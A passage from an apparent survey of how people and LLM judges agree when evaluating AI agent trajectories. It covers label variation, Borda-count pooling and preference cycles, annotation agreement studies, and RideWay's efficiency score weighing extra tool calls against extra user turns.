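Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from plausible differences between annotators who are giving their best judgement. Plank calls these plausible differences human label variation and avoids the word "disagreement", which implies that the views cannot all be right. The experts who imagined losses of 10 and 200 are a case in point. Plank also notes that telling errors from genuine variation is still an unsolved problem. The three causes do, however, predict different responses to the same treatment:

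| Cause | Same person judges the pair again | Annotators get more training | The question states the user, the loss and the price of a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Often changes the answer | Disagreement falls | Little effect |
| Missing facts | Usually fills the gap the same way | Little effect, unless the training fills the gap | Disagreement falls |
| Different values | Gives the same answer | Little effect | Disagreement remains |

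Even when a question is precise, people can disagree because they have different values. Suppose Ana and Ben know that a wrong terminal means a missed flight and a $200 rebooking fee, and that two extra calls take 20 seconds and lower the risk from 5% to 1%. The calls save $8 on average. Ana may still find the wait irritating, while Ben would wait five minutes to avoid a nasty surprise, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. They can't work out from facts about flights how many seconds a given risk is worth, but researchers can estimate such exchange rates from people's choices, as *RideWay* did for ride-hailing.

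Using training as a test requires some care, because training can also make annotators agree by telling them what to prefer. If Ana and Ben both learn ToolEval's rule that trying more APIs is better, they will agree more often, but Ana will dislike waiting as much as before.

The best evidence on how common each cause is comes from ordinary chatbot answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two collections of paired answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which at least three people had judged each pair. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes, often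 several to one pair.

| Cause of the divided preference | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Mistakes in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from annotator error. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because their scheme has no category for an annotator who clicked the wrong button or stopped reading. Its "Mistakes in the answers" category covers only flaws that some annotators missed or minded less than others did. Someone looking for a sensible reason behind a divided vote will usually find one, whether or not it was the real reason. The three researchers who assigned the causes also agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.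 Still, the most common cause, how much detail people want, is closely related to how much checking they want.

ToolLLM doesn't give enough information to sort its experts' disagreement in this way, because it reports neither repeat judgements nor a second round with a more precise question. Missing facts are a likely cause, though, since the requests had no real users and each expert had to guess how serious a mistake would be. Adding a sentence about the user to each request and asking the experts again would have shown how much of the disagreement came from missing facts.

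Ding and colleagues observed something similar in a language model. In a game with three boxes and one prize, the model could pay to inspect a box or commit to one. It followed the best policy in 23% of games when it didn't know the odds for each box, and in 94% when it did.

### What pooling does to the differences

Evaluators often combine many people's judgements into one score, for example by counting wins or training a model to predict which option people will choose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what the trained model learns when the data leave out something that influenced the choices, which they call hidden context. It can be the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. In the flight example, it is the loss the annotator had in mind.

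They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the standard training method ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

Borda count of a path = the share of people who prefer it to another path, averaged over all the other paths

This rule counts how many people prefer a path but ignores how much the choice matters to them. Suppose three quarters of users face a loss of 10 and one quarter a loss of 200. The short path wins 75% of the votes, but its average cost is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.875, against 0.75 × 3.1 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.575 for the cross-checking path. The short path is better by 1.6 for each user in the majority but worse by 6 for each user in the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students,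 so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which hurts the few who need it.

More votes would not solve this. If the minority's loss from the short path were 60 instead of 200, they would still prefer the cross-checking path and the vote would still be 75 to 25, but the short path's average loss would drop to 22.5, making it the better path overall. The same votes are therefore compatible with either path being better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons alone cannot always reveal which option has the highest average value, however many comparisons are collected. They also warn that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous.

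Slips cause less trouble than differences in values. If the noise in people's judgements is random and affects every option alike, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. It therefore helps to know whether annotators disagree because of slips or values before hiring more of them, because a larger panel averages out only the slips. The pooled score may also hide the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences tended to favour one answer about as decisively when annotators were split as when they agreed.

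A Borda count also depends on which other paths are being compared. Suppose we add a two-call path that checks a better source and leaves a 2% error, and that three judges assume a loss of 10 while two assume a loss of 60. The first three judges prefer the one-call path, then the two-call path, then the three-call path. The other two rank the two-call path first and the one-call path last. The one-call path beats each rival by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and its Borda count is 0.6. The two-call path gets only 40% of the votes against the one-call path but all of them against the three-call path, so it comes first with a Borda count of 0.7. If we remove the three-call path, which no judge ranked first, the one-call path comes first instead.

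*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure among those that preference training inherits from the Borda count. It also says the comparison with voting is limited, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible outputs and changes as developers collect more data. A leaderboard is more like an election. Ranking agents by their average win rate against all the others is a Borda count, so adding a weak agent can change which of two stronger agents ranks higher. Ranking them by win rate against one fixed baseline avoids this particular problem.

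### When majorities form a cycle

Counting majorities for each pair of paths can also fail by producing no winner. This cannot happen if the judges differ only in the loss they imagine and never face a tie. For any two paths, the one with more calls and fewer errors becomes the better choice above a certain loss. If an odd number of judges are ordered by the loss they imagine, the middle judge is therefore always on the majority's side. The majority's ranking is the same as that judge's, which has no cycle.

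Judges who also assign different penalties to calls and questions can produce one. Suppose an asking path makes one call, asks the user one question, and has a 2% chance of error. Ana and Ben both assign a penalty of 1 to a call and 5 to a question, but Ana assumes a loss of 10 from an error and Ben a loss of 200. Cara hates waiting for tools and doesn't mind questions, so she assigns a penalty of 5 to a call and 1 to a question, with a loss of 100 from an error.

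| Judge | Short path | Cross-checking path | Asking path | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 3.1 | 6.2 | Short, cross-checking, asking |
| Ben | 11 | 5 | 10 | Cross-checking, asking, short |
| Cara | 10 | 16 | 8 | Asking, short, cross-checking |

Ana and Cara prefer the short path to the cross-checking path. Ana and Ben prefer the cross-checking path to the asking path. Ben and Cara prefer the asking path to the short path. Each path wins one comparison and loses the other, both by two votes to one, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. In a knockout contest, the path left out of the first round wins. Under the Borda count, all three paths tie at 0.5.

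Each judge is consistent, so neither training nor a second round of voting would remove the cycle. The short path has the lowest total cost, at 22.5 against 24.1 and 24.2, but that favours it only if one unit of Ana's cost matters as much as one unit of Ben's or Cara's, which we can't infer from their rankings. Another way to choose, from Simon's treatment of group decisions, is to look for an option that meets every member's minimum. If Ana will accept any cost up to 7, and Ben and Cara any cost up to 10, only the asking path satisfies all three, even though two of them prefer the cross-checking path to it. With stricter limits, no path would satisfy all three.

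## Annotation studies: how often people agree about results, steps and efficiency

Decision theory explains why two careful experts might rank paths differently. To measure how often they do, researchers have several people label the same paths independently, judging whether each path succeeded, whether its steps were good, or whether it was efficient. People agree most about success and probably somewhat less about steps. The little evidence on efficiency suggests that they agree even less about it.

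### Did the path succeed?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 paths from four language models doing web browser tasks that ranged from shopping to IT administration. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, divided the paths among themselves. For each path, they reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning, then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions in a loop.

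A second expert labelled only the paths that GPT-4o took on WebArena, a set of copies of shopping, map, forum and other sites. The two experts agreed on whether a path succeeded 89.3% of the time. This figure covers at most 100 of the 1,302 paths and doesn't include judgments about side effects or repetition. The experts judged about 42% of GPT-4o's WebArena paths successful. If each expert had judged 42% successful, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.78.

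A breakdown in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the benchmark's labels were easy to assign. In 707 of the 1,302 paths the agent ran out of steps, and the experts marked 94% of those as failures. Someone who marked all 707 as failures and the rest as successes, without reading any of them, would match 75% of the experts' labels.

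Paths that the agent completed alone were harder to judge. Rosset and colleagues had their own expert rejudge 30 such paths that the benchmark counted as successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one of these, the agent was supposed to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. The original experts' 89.3% agreement implies that a second expert from their team would have rejected about four of the 30. The sample is small, but it suggests that people on one team agree partly because they share conventions about what counts as success.

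Written criteria can have a similar effect. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read images and then act through tools, for instance by working out quantities from product photos and filling a shopping cart. Three experts independently passed or failed the same 100 paths. On average, two experts agreed on 89.3% of the paths, coincidentally the same figure as for WebArena, with a kappa of 0.782. All three therefore agreed on about 84 paths and split two to one on about 16.

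Ma and colleagues wanted these experts and their LLM judge to do the same job, so they gave the experts the judge's instructions, the completion criteria for each task, and a list of the changes each path had made to the database. But an expert who knows which changes should appear in the database has less need to decide what the user would have accepted. The 89.3% is therefore stronger evidence that experts can apply a written standard in the same way than that they would have chosen the same standard on their own.

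In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts judge how well three coding agents had met the 365 requirements of 55 small AI-development tasks. One requirement, for example, was to produce images at 1080p resolution and save them in a certain folder. The experts discussed basic standards beforehand but otherwise had minimal instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture the biases of ordinary human evaluation. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, which is a lot for questions this concrete.

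The judging took about 58 hours. The three experts then debated for another 28.5 hours until they reached a consensus on every requirement. For one of the agents, one expert's judgments differed from that consensus on 24% of the requirements, while the majority vote differed on only 6%. This comparison overstates the majority vote's accuracy because the same three people cast the votes and wrote the consensus.

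Zhuge and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to missed evidence, such as an error message that revealed a small but severe bug, and some to different views about how to resolve an ambiguity. Debate corrects oversights, because an expert who missed an error message has a good reason to change the label once a colleague points it out. But an expert who reads an ambiguous requirement differently may give way only because the group has to produce one answer, so a consensus can hide differences that would return with the next group of experts.

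A benchmark can also leave out awkward paths. For *OSReward* (2026), a test for judges of agents that operate computers, three annotators label each path independently, and a later review discards paths with remaining quality problems instead of forcing a label on them. This is sensible for a test set, but if the discarded paths are the hardest to judge, people will agree more about the benchmark than about what agents do in everyday use.

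### Were the steps good?

Rosset and colleagues had the same people judge both the outcome and the process of each path. Their dataset, CUAVerifierBench, includes 106 paths by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase first practised on ten paths with known answers. At least two of them then judged each of the 106 paths.

The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent worked, given the obstacles it met. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login wall fails on outcome, yet can get full marks for process. The annotators gave a yes-or-no verdict on process and also scored it against a list of criteria that a language model had written for the task:

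process score = points earned ÷ points available on the criteria that apply

A score of 0.8 or more counts as a good process. The annotators answered once on their own and then again after reading the verdict of the Universal Verifier, an LLM judge that the team had built. For the 103 paths with two raters, they agreed with each other as follows:

| Question | On their own | After reading the judge's verdict |
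|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 79.6%, kappa 0.57 | 82.5%, kappa 0.53 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8%, kappa 0.45 | 72.8%, kappa 0.40 |
| Process, score of at least 0.8 | 68.9%, kappa 0.36 | Not measured |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that evaluating process is inherently more subjective than evaluating outcome. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Working on their own, the annotators disagreed about the outcome of 21 paths and the process of 28, and a gap of seven paths out of 103 could easily be chance. The 68.9% also partly reflects the cut-off. The two annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average, so one might give a path 0.7 and the other 0.9, which the cut-off converts into opposite labels.

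After reading the judge's verdict, the annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure when the judge had pointed out a failure. These changes are a better clue to why the annotators disagreed. Errors like these are oversights that annotators can correct when shown the evidence. For example, one annotator initially gave too much credit to an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions. The agent had applied all the right filters, but a cheaper car was still visible in the results.

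The annotators also changed 25 process labels but still disagreed about process on 28 of the 103 paths. One would expect this if they applied different standards to the steps, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a new disagreement also arises when only one of two annotators accepts the judge's point.

The process guidelines barely address whether short paths are better than ones that cross-check. An agent loses points for giving up after a single failed attempt or for skipping a required step. The list of avoidable mistakes does not include redundant calls, though an agent does lose points for unrequested changes with real side effects. Like ToolEval's exploration criterion, the guidelines penalize an agent more for doing too little than for doing too much.

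Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, went further and collected a label for every step. They ran five language models on 200 tasks, from answering questions with web searches to handling customer-service requests, which gave 1,000 paths with 8,509 steps. Each annotator had a computer science degree and at least a year's experience with language models, and had passed a test. Two annotators labelled each path independently, using three labels:

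| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct and moves the task forward | Calls the right tool; notices and corrects an earlier error |
| 0 | Reasonable, but has little effect | A valid web address returns an error; the agent restates what it already knows |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Misreads a result; breaks a policy; repeats a failed call without changing anything |

The annotators agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. Fan and colleagues included a neutral label because an agent often has to try things before it knows how an environment works, and they did not want to count necessary exploration as an error.

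The guidelines don't make clear which label a check should get. Suppose the agent in the airport booking looks up the flight a second time and nothing has changed. A step gets +1 if it supplies information that "meaningfully reduces task uncertainty", and a confirmation arguably does. A step gets 0 if it has a negligible effect on progress, and this lookup fits that description too. An expert who likes cross-checking could therefore defend +1, while one who likes short paths could defend 0.

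Disagreement of this kind would hardly affect the overall agreement rate. By the averages Fan and colleagues report, only about 5% of steps ended up neutral, whereas annotators initially disagreed on 10.9% of all steps. They could have disagreed about every neutral step and still reached 89.1% agreement.

### How much of the agreement came from the aids

Fan and colleagues took two measures to make labelling easier, and both affect what the 89.1% means.

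One is an error-propagation rule, under which annotators label every later step that depends on an error as −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose an agent reads the wrong terminal in step 2 of a six-step path and uses it in every step that follows. Two annotators who both notice the mistake will agree on five labels because of one judgement, and if only one of them notices it, they will disagree on all five. The 8,509 labels therefore represent far fewer independent decisions, so the agreement figure is less precise than it would be with that many independent labels.

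The other measure was to show the annotators reference material. In pilot studies, many steps in complex environments, such as open web research and customer service, were ambiguous, and annotators agreed less about them. In the main study, annotators could therefore consult the official solutions and three language models' step labels, but Fan and colleagues told them to check each step for themselves. The final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which the team takes as a sign that the annotators judged independently.

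That figure rules out wholesale copying, but copying only in doubtful cases would be enough to raise agreement. Suppose two annotators always agree on the 70% of steps that are clear, and agree half the time on the other 30%. Their overall agreement is 85%. If both instead follow the same model's label on a third of the doubtful steps, agreement rises to 90%, although they have copied only a tenth of all labels. The final labels could still match the model's on just 70% of steps. The official solutions may also have had an effect, which a comparison with the models' labels can't detect.

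The size of these effects is unknown, but two more annotators could estimate it well by labeling a few hundred of the steps without the aids. Until then, the 89.1% measures agreement between trained people who shared a rulebook and a set of suggested answers. It doesn't contradict the 72.8% agreement on process in CUAVerifierBench, where people judged whole paths with a list of criteria but no suggested verdict.

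### Was the path efficient?

The most direct evidence on efficiency is older and comes from household problems. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 problems written with the help of GPT-4, most of which require using everyday objects in unusual ways. Three crowd workers graded each answer, which came from either a person or a language model, as efficient, feasible but less efficient, or wrong in one of several ways. There was a separate grade for correctly recognising that a problem has no solution. The workers' agreement averaged a kappa of 0.71.

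The workers disagreed more often about whether a solution was efficient than about the other distinctions, although Tian and colleagues give no separate kappa for efficiency. Part of the reason was that some workers didn't know the best solution. In one problem, a hotel guest wants to heat leftover pizza using an iron, foil, an electric kettle and a few other things, without letting the iron touch the pizza. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle, while a person suggested ironing the wrapped pizza. A worker who doesn't think of using the iron may well consider the kettle efficient.

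The same can happen with software. An expert who doesn't know that one call returns both the terminal and the departure time will see nothing wrong with a path that makes two calls. This disagreement comes from missing facts, and it would disappear if someone showed both experts the shorter path.

To deal with this, Tian and colleagues gave each generated answer to a solvable problem the worst of its three grades instead of the majority grade, and found that this made the labels more accurate. Whether it would help elsewhere depends on why people disagree. If each worker has a 40% chance of knowing a better solution, a majority vote catches an inefficient answer 35% of the time, while the worst-grade rule catches it 78% of the time. But if each worker has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to an efficient answer, a majority vote rejects that answer 3% of the time, and the worst-grade rule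 rejects it 27% of the time.

For agents, wrong objections are a serious risk because a check can look like a wasted step. *MacGyver* defines a solution as efficient if it has no redundant steps and the problem probably can't be solved with fewer steps or less labour. By that definition, a path that includes a cross-check is inefficient whenever a shorter one would have worked. Under the worst-grade rule, a single expert who dislikes checks could lower the grade of every path that includes them, even if the other two experts thought the checks worthwhile.

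### The human ceiling

These figures are also needed to interpret tests of LLM judges. As with ToolEval, a judge's rate of agreement with people means little unless we know how often people agree with each other, which is often called the human ceiling.

A judge that agrees with itself may still disagree with other evaluators. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several ways of scoring the same 2,160 customer-service paths. An LLM judge that graded each path twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it matched the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time.

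Comparisons between LLM judges and people also have to use the same measure. Lù and colleagues found that when the best of their 12 LLM judges passed a WebArena path, the experts had also passed it 70% of the time. The 89.3% agreement between experts implies that when one expert passed a path by GPT-4o, another would also pass it about 87% of the time. By this measure, the LLM judges of early 2025 agreed with experts much less often than experts agreed with each other.

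Two studies from 2026 allow a closer comparison:

| Judge and question | Two people | Judge and the people's combined label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet on success (Ma and colleagues) | 89.3%, kappa 0.78 | 86%, kappa 0.71 |
| Universal Verifier on outcome, before people saw its verdict (Rosset and colleagues) | 79.6%, kappa 0.57 | 79%, kappa 0.39 |
| Universal Verifier on outcome, after people saw its verdict | 82.5%, kappa 0.53 | 91%, kappa 0.63 |
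| Universal Verifier on process score, before people saw its verdict | 68.9%, kappa 0.36 | 74%, kappa 0.43 |

Rosset and colleagues write that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Their table supports this for process. For outcome, they rely on a kappa of 0.58, averaged over three runs, which uses the labels people gave after reading the verifier's verdict. With the labels people gave before reading it, kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two people. The percentages of agreement were nearly equal, but the verifier failed most paths, including 62% of those that people had passed, so much of its agreement with people would be expected by chance.

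The Universal Verifier may still be a good judge. On outcome, people changed their minds in its favour 33 times out of 34, often because it had detected something they had missed. Some may also have deferred to a confidently worded explanation. To test this, the team could have shown annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts and counted how many they accepted.

A judge can exceed the ceiling by agreeing with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every path has a true label and each person gets it wrong 10% of the time, independently. Two people then agree on 82% of paths. A perfect judge would agree with each person on 90% and with the majority of three on 97%. Zhuge and colleagues saw something like this with their judge, which can open a coding agent's files and locate the relevant code. For one agent, the judge matched the experts' consensus on about 90% of requirements,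 while individual experts matched it on 86% on average.

For the same reason, the 86% that Ma and colleagues report for the judge is further below human performance than a comparison with 89.3% suggests. It measures how often the judge agreed with the majority of the three experts. The individual experts agreed with that majority about 95% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each expert's own vote counted towards the majority.

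When people differ in their values, scoring a judge against the majority label can make it look better than it is. Suppose 60% of people always prefer the short path and 40% always prefer the cross-checking path. Two people chosen at random agree 52% of the time. A judge that always picks the short path scores 100% against the majority label of a large panel, although 40% of people would reject all its choices. A high score against a majority label is reassuring if the minority made mistakes, but not if they wanted something different.

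### From labels to preferences

None of these studies asked people to choose between two correct paths, so they can't confirm or refute the disagreement that the ToolLLM team reported. People can agree on labels but disagree about which path they prefer, or the reverse.

Suppose 50 requests each have a short path and a cross-checking path, and all 100 paths succeed without bad steps. Ana and Ben could give every path the same labels and still prefer opposite paths on every request. They could also disagree about a label but agree on the ranking. Suppose Ana gives two paths process scores of 0.7 and 0.9, and Ben, who is more lenient, gives them 0.8 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.8, they disagree about whether the first path passes, but both rank the second path higher.

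Adding up step labels doesn't rank paths sensibly either. Fan and colleagues found that their smallest model completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. On difficult tasks it tended to stop early, before it could make many mistakes. Among successful paths, scoring by the share of correct steps would penalize any check that annotators had labelled neutral, without settling how useful the check was.

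*AgentProcessBench* does have the paths needed for a direct test. It has five paths for each of 200 tasks, and 472 of the 1,000 paths succeeded, so at least 68 tasks must have two or more successful paths. Researchers could show experts pairs of successful paths for the same task and ask which is better, with and without a sentence about how much a mistake would harm the user.

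## Preference experiments: how people weigh extra calls against extra questions

Han and colleagues ran much the same experiment for *RideWay*, their test for ride-hailing agents. They showed people two successful paths for the same request, asked which was more efficient, and used the votes to estimate how much an extra tool call or an extra message to the user counts against a path. People clearly disliked extra messages, but their votes on extra calls are harder to interpret.

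The test has 58 tasks in Chinese, such as picking up two friends or fitting an errand with three stops around a trip to the airport. Each of 24 language models attempted every task three times, with GPT-4.1 simulating the user, which produced 4,176 paths. A panel of three other models judged which paths had succeeded, and a person who rechecked 75 of the panel's verdicts agreed with 68 of them.

Han and colleagues then paired successful paths for the same task. Some pairs differed only in tool calls, some differed only in turns, and in others one path used more calls but fewer turns. A turn is any message the agent sends to the user, whether or not it asks a question. Annotators read both transcripts and the task's grading criteria, then picked the more efficient path or declared a tie. The team used 320 votes on 44 tasks to fit a score and kept 80 votes on the other 14 tasks to test it.

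### From votes to a score

A complicated trip needs more calls than a simple one, so raw counts would penalise agents for getting hard tasks. To correct for this, annotators did each task themselves as customer-service agents, with the same tools and simulated user. Each task's reference effort is the median number of calls and turns they needed, which averages 7.5 calls and 9.1 turns across tasks. The annotators' highest and lowest counts for a task were usually about two calls and two turns apart, but on one task the three annotators made 16, 19 and 24 calls.

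The score counts only effort beyond this reference:

excess calls = calls − reference calls, or 0 if the agent made fewer

excess turns = turns − reference turns, or 0 if the agent took fewer

An agent therefore gains nothing by being quicker than people. Each path then has a cost:

cost = *a* × excess calls + *b* × excess turns

To find *a* and *b*, Han and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate strengths from paired comparisons. It converts the difference between two costs into a probability:

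chance of preferring path A to path B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cost of A − cost of B))

If the costs are equal, the chance is 50%. The best fit to the 320 votes was *a* = 0.1235 and *b* = 0.2448, so an extra turn counted about twice as much as an extra call. The 90% interval for that ratio is 1.4 to 3.0.

The final score, which they call Efficiency Utility, is

success × 0.8838^(excess calls) × 0.7829^(excess turns)

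where success is 1 or 0, and the two decimals are e^(−*a*) and e^(−*b*). The form comes from Success weighted by Path Length, an older measure for navigation.

Suppose a task has a reference effort of six calls and five turns, and an agent succeeds with eight calls and six turns. The agent used two extra calls and one extra turn, so it scores 0.8838² × 0.7829, or about 0.61.

The 0.61 is used to predict how often people will prefer the path, and doesn't mean that the path is 61% as good as one at reference effort. Under the model, the chance of preferring path A to path B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores. A path scoring 0.61 should therefore win 0.61 ÷ 1.61 = 38% of votes against a path scoring 1.

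The penalties also give a rule for when to ask. Suppose the agent in the airport booking has already used up its reference effort and still needs the terminal. Looking up the flight with one call would lower its score to 0.88, while asking "Which terminal?" would lower it to 0.78. The two options score almost the same if the lookup takes two calls, but asking is better if it takes three, because the lookup would then lower the score to 0.69.

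### How the score did on new votes

Han and colleagues had set aside 80 votes, of which 75 favoured one path over the other. In 59 of those 75, the score ranked the voter's preferred path higher.

| Pairs | Number | Score picked the preferred path |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs with a preference | 75 | 78.7% |
| Excess turns differ | 53 | 90.6% |
| Excess turns differ by 1 to 3 | 12 | 58.3% |
| Excess turns differ by more than 3 | 41 | 100% |
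| Only tool calls differ | 22 | 50% |

The 90.6% depends heavily on easy pairs. When one agent sent at least four more unnecessary messages than the other, the annotator always preferred the one that sent fewer. When the gap was one to three messages, the score matched the annotator's preference in only 7 of 12 pairs.

Simpler rules did about as well as the full score. Adding excess calls and turns with equal weight predicted the vote in 58 of the 75 pairs. Choosing the path with fewer excess turns, and using calls only to break ties, predicted 60. We therefore can't determine from these votes whether a turn should count as much as one call or two, or even whether penalizing calls helps. Turns alone predicted 49 of the 53 votes where turns differed, one more than the full score, and on the other 22 pairs the full score did no better than chance.

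Other evidence suggests that people dislike extra calls on average. When Han and colleagues refitted the model to random resamples of the 320 calibration votes, the penalty for calls was above zero every time. They also had an annotator sort eight successful paths for each of ten held-out tasks into four levels of efficiency. The annotator's rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.49 with the full score and 0.41 with tool calls alone, where 1 means two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated.

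These results may be compatible if a count can identify a very wasteful path but can't show which of two reasonable paths is better. For example, a count is enough to flag the agent that made 25 calls to book a ride to a McDonald's, partly because it searched for five wrong guesses before using the destination it already had.

### Why the votes split 11 to 11

In the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, 11 votes went to the path with fewer calls and 11 to the path with more. Each vote concerns a different pair, and most pairs in the study had a single vote from the same main annotator, so the even split doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree about extra calls. One person with consistent preferences would produce the same split if the extra calls were useful in 11 pairs and wasted in the other 11.

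Han and colleagues examined the 11 pairs that the score got wrong and concluded that the extra calls in all of them served mainly to verify something. In one pair, the user wanted to plan a sightseeing circuit. The preferred path used 28 calls and the other used 20. Of the 28, 18 checked travel times between stops before the agent settled on a route.

In another case, the user had asked for a male driver and no smoking, then changed the time of the ride. The five-call path lost those preferences, while the ten-call path matched drivers again and restored them on both bookings. The panel passed the shorter path even though it gave the user a worse ride, so this is hardly a dispute about efficiency. The annotator may have preferred the better outcome.

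The classification also covers only the longer paths that won, not those that lost in the other 11 pairs. If the losing paths also consisted mostly of checks, usefulness would not explain the votes. A researcher who already knows that the longer path won may also be more inclined to judge its extra calls useful.

A second annotator provides better evidence. Without seeing the original votes, this annotator labelled 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls. The two annotators agreed on 18 pairs (78.3%, kappa 0.658), while the score agreed with one of them on 12 and with the other on 14. Both annotators evidently saw something in the transcripts that the number of calls doesn't capture, and this is the main reason for the even split. Only the five pairs they labelled differently are evidence that people disagree.

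The annotators may not have had opposite preferences in all five of those disagreements, because they could also declare a tie. In some of the five, one annotator may have called a tie while the other chose a side. The annotators probably called a fair number of ties, because the kappa implies a chance agreement of about 36%, whereas two people who used only the labels "A" and "B", about equally often, would agree by chance about 50% of the time.

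The two annotators agreed on all 17 further pairs, in which turns differed. People therefore seem to agree more about wasted messages than about wasted calls, though the samples are small. If the five disagreements were spread at random over all 40 pairs, all five would fall in the tool-only group about 5% of the time. That group has only 23 pairs, so the true agreement rate on tool calls could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to 90%.

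### A narrower question than ToolLLM's

The instructions also made agreement easier. Annotators were told that both paths succeeded and were asked to pick the more efficient one, meaning the one with fewer avoidable detours such as redundant calls or needless back-and-forth. They had to ignore tone, courtesy and style.

This removes much of the dispute that the ToolLLM team described. A second flight lookup may annoy Ana and please Ben, but both may well agree that the path without it had fewer detours. Han and colleagues didn't ask people which path they preferred, so we don't know how much agreement would have dropped.

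The annotators were also reading about someone else's trip, so they didn't wait for the calls or miss a flight when an agent skipped one. The score reflects this distance because it gives an extra call the same penalty whether a mistake would mean a short walk or a missed flight. In the cost-of-error model, that difference determines whether a check is worthwhile.

Most pairs had a single vote, from one main annotator, so the fitted penalties reflect that person's taste about as much as anyone else's. The 1.4-to-3.0 interval accounts for sampling variation in the votes but not for differences between annotators. All the tasks concern ride-hailing in Chinese, and Han and colleagues warn that the weights may reflect local norms about how much a service agent should ask or check. For example, customers who are used to confirming everything might hardly notice another question.

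### Why the most successful model came tenth

MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of the 24 models, at 87.4%, but ranked tenth on Efficiency Utility. Han and colleagues present this as the clearest case of a successful model that burdens its users. However, the success rate covers all 58 tasks, while the efficiency ranking covers only the 14 held-out tasks, on which MiMo succeeded 78.6% of the time.

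| Model | Success, 58 tasks | Success, 14 tasks | Average score when successful | Efficiency Utility | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (non-thinking) | 75.3% | 88.1% | 0.80 | 0.705 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6% | 88.1% | 0.69 | 0.606 | 9 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 87.4% | 78.6% | 0.75 | 0.590 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.2% | 76.2% | 0.58 | 0.443 | 14 |

Ranked by success alone, MiMo would have tied for seventh on those 14 tasks, so most of its fall from first to tenth comes from the change of tasks and at most three places from inefficiency. A more informative comparison is between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which succeeded equally often on the 14 tasks, although Claude's successful paths scored 11 points lower on average.

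The ranks are rough because there are so few tasks, and the interval for the first-placed model overlaps with those of every model down to thirteenth. Han and colleagues report that MiMo and Gemini fell behind mainly because they made extra tool calls. The two models' scores therefore depend on the penalty that failed to predict votes on new tasks. Some of the extra calls may also have been checks that a user would have welcomed.

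The way the leaderboard combines efficiency with success is also a problem. It averages the scores of successful paths with zeros for failures, so an agent that always succeeds but takes two more calls and one more turn than the reference ties with an agent that matches the reference effort but fails 39% of the time. Few travellers would consider those two agents equally good, and no annotator compared a successful path with a failed one.

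We can't settle this trade-off from the size of the penalties, because in a Bradley–Terry model that size depends on how consistently people vote. If people had leaned the same way but voted more consistently, both *a* and *b* could have doubled. Successful paths would keep the same order, but the path in the worked example would score 0.37 instead of 0.61, and inefficient agents would drop further behind unreliable ones. Han and colleagues tried replacing the exponential with 1 ÷ (1 + cost), which barely changed the ranking. That is a mild test, because the new formula gives the example path 0.67, close to the original 0.61.

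### Questions that users don't mind

There is good reason to count an extra question more heavily than an extra search, because a question takes a person's time rather than the agent's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses a model in which one person oversees several agents. In that setting, a question that an agent could have answered by searching may also delay a question that only the person can answer.

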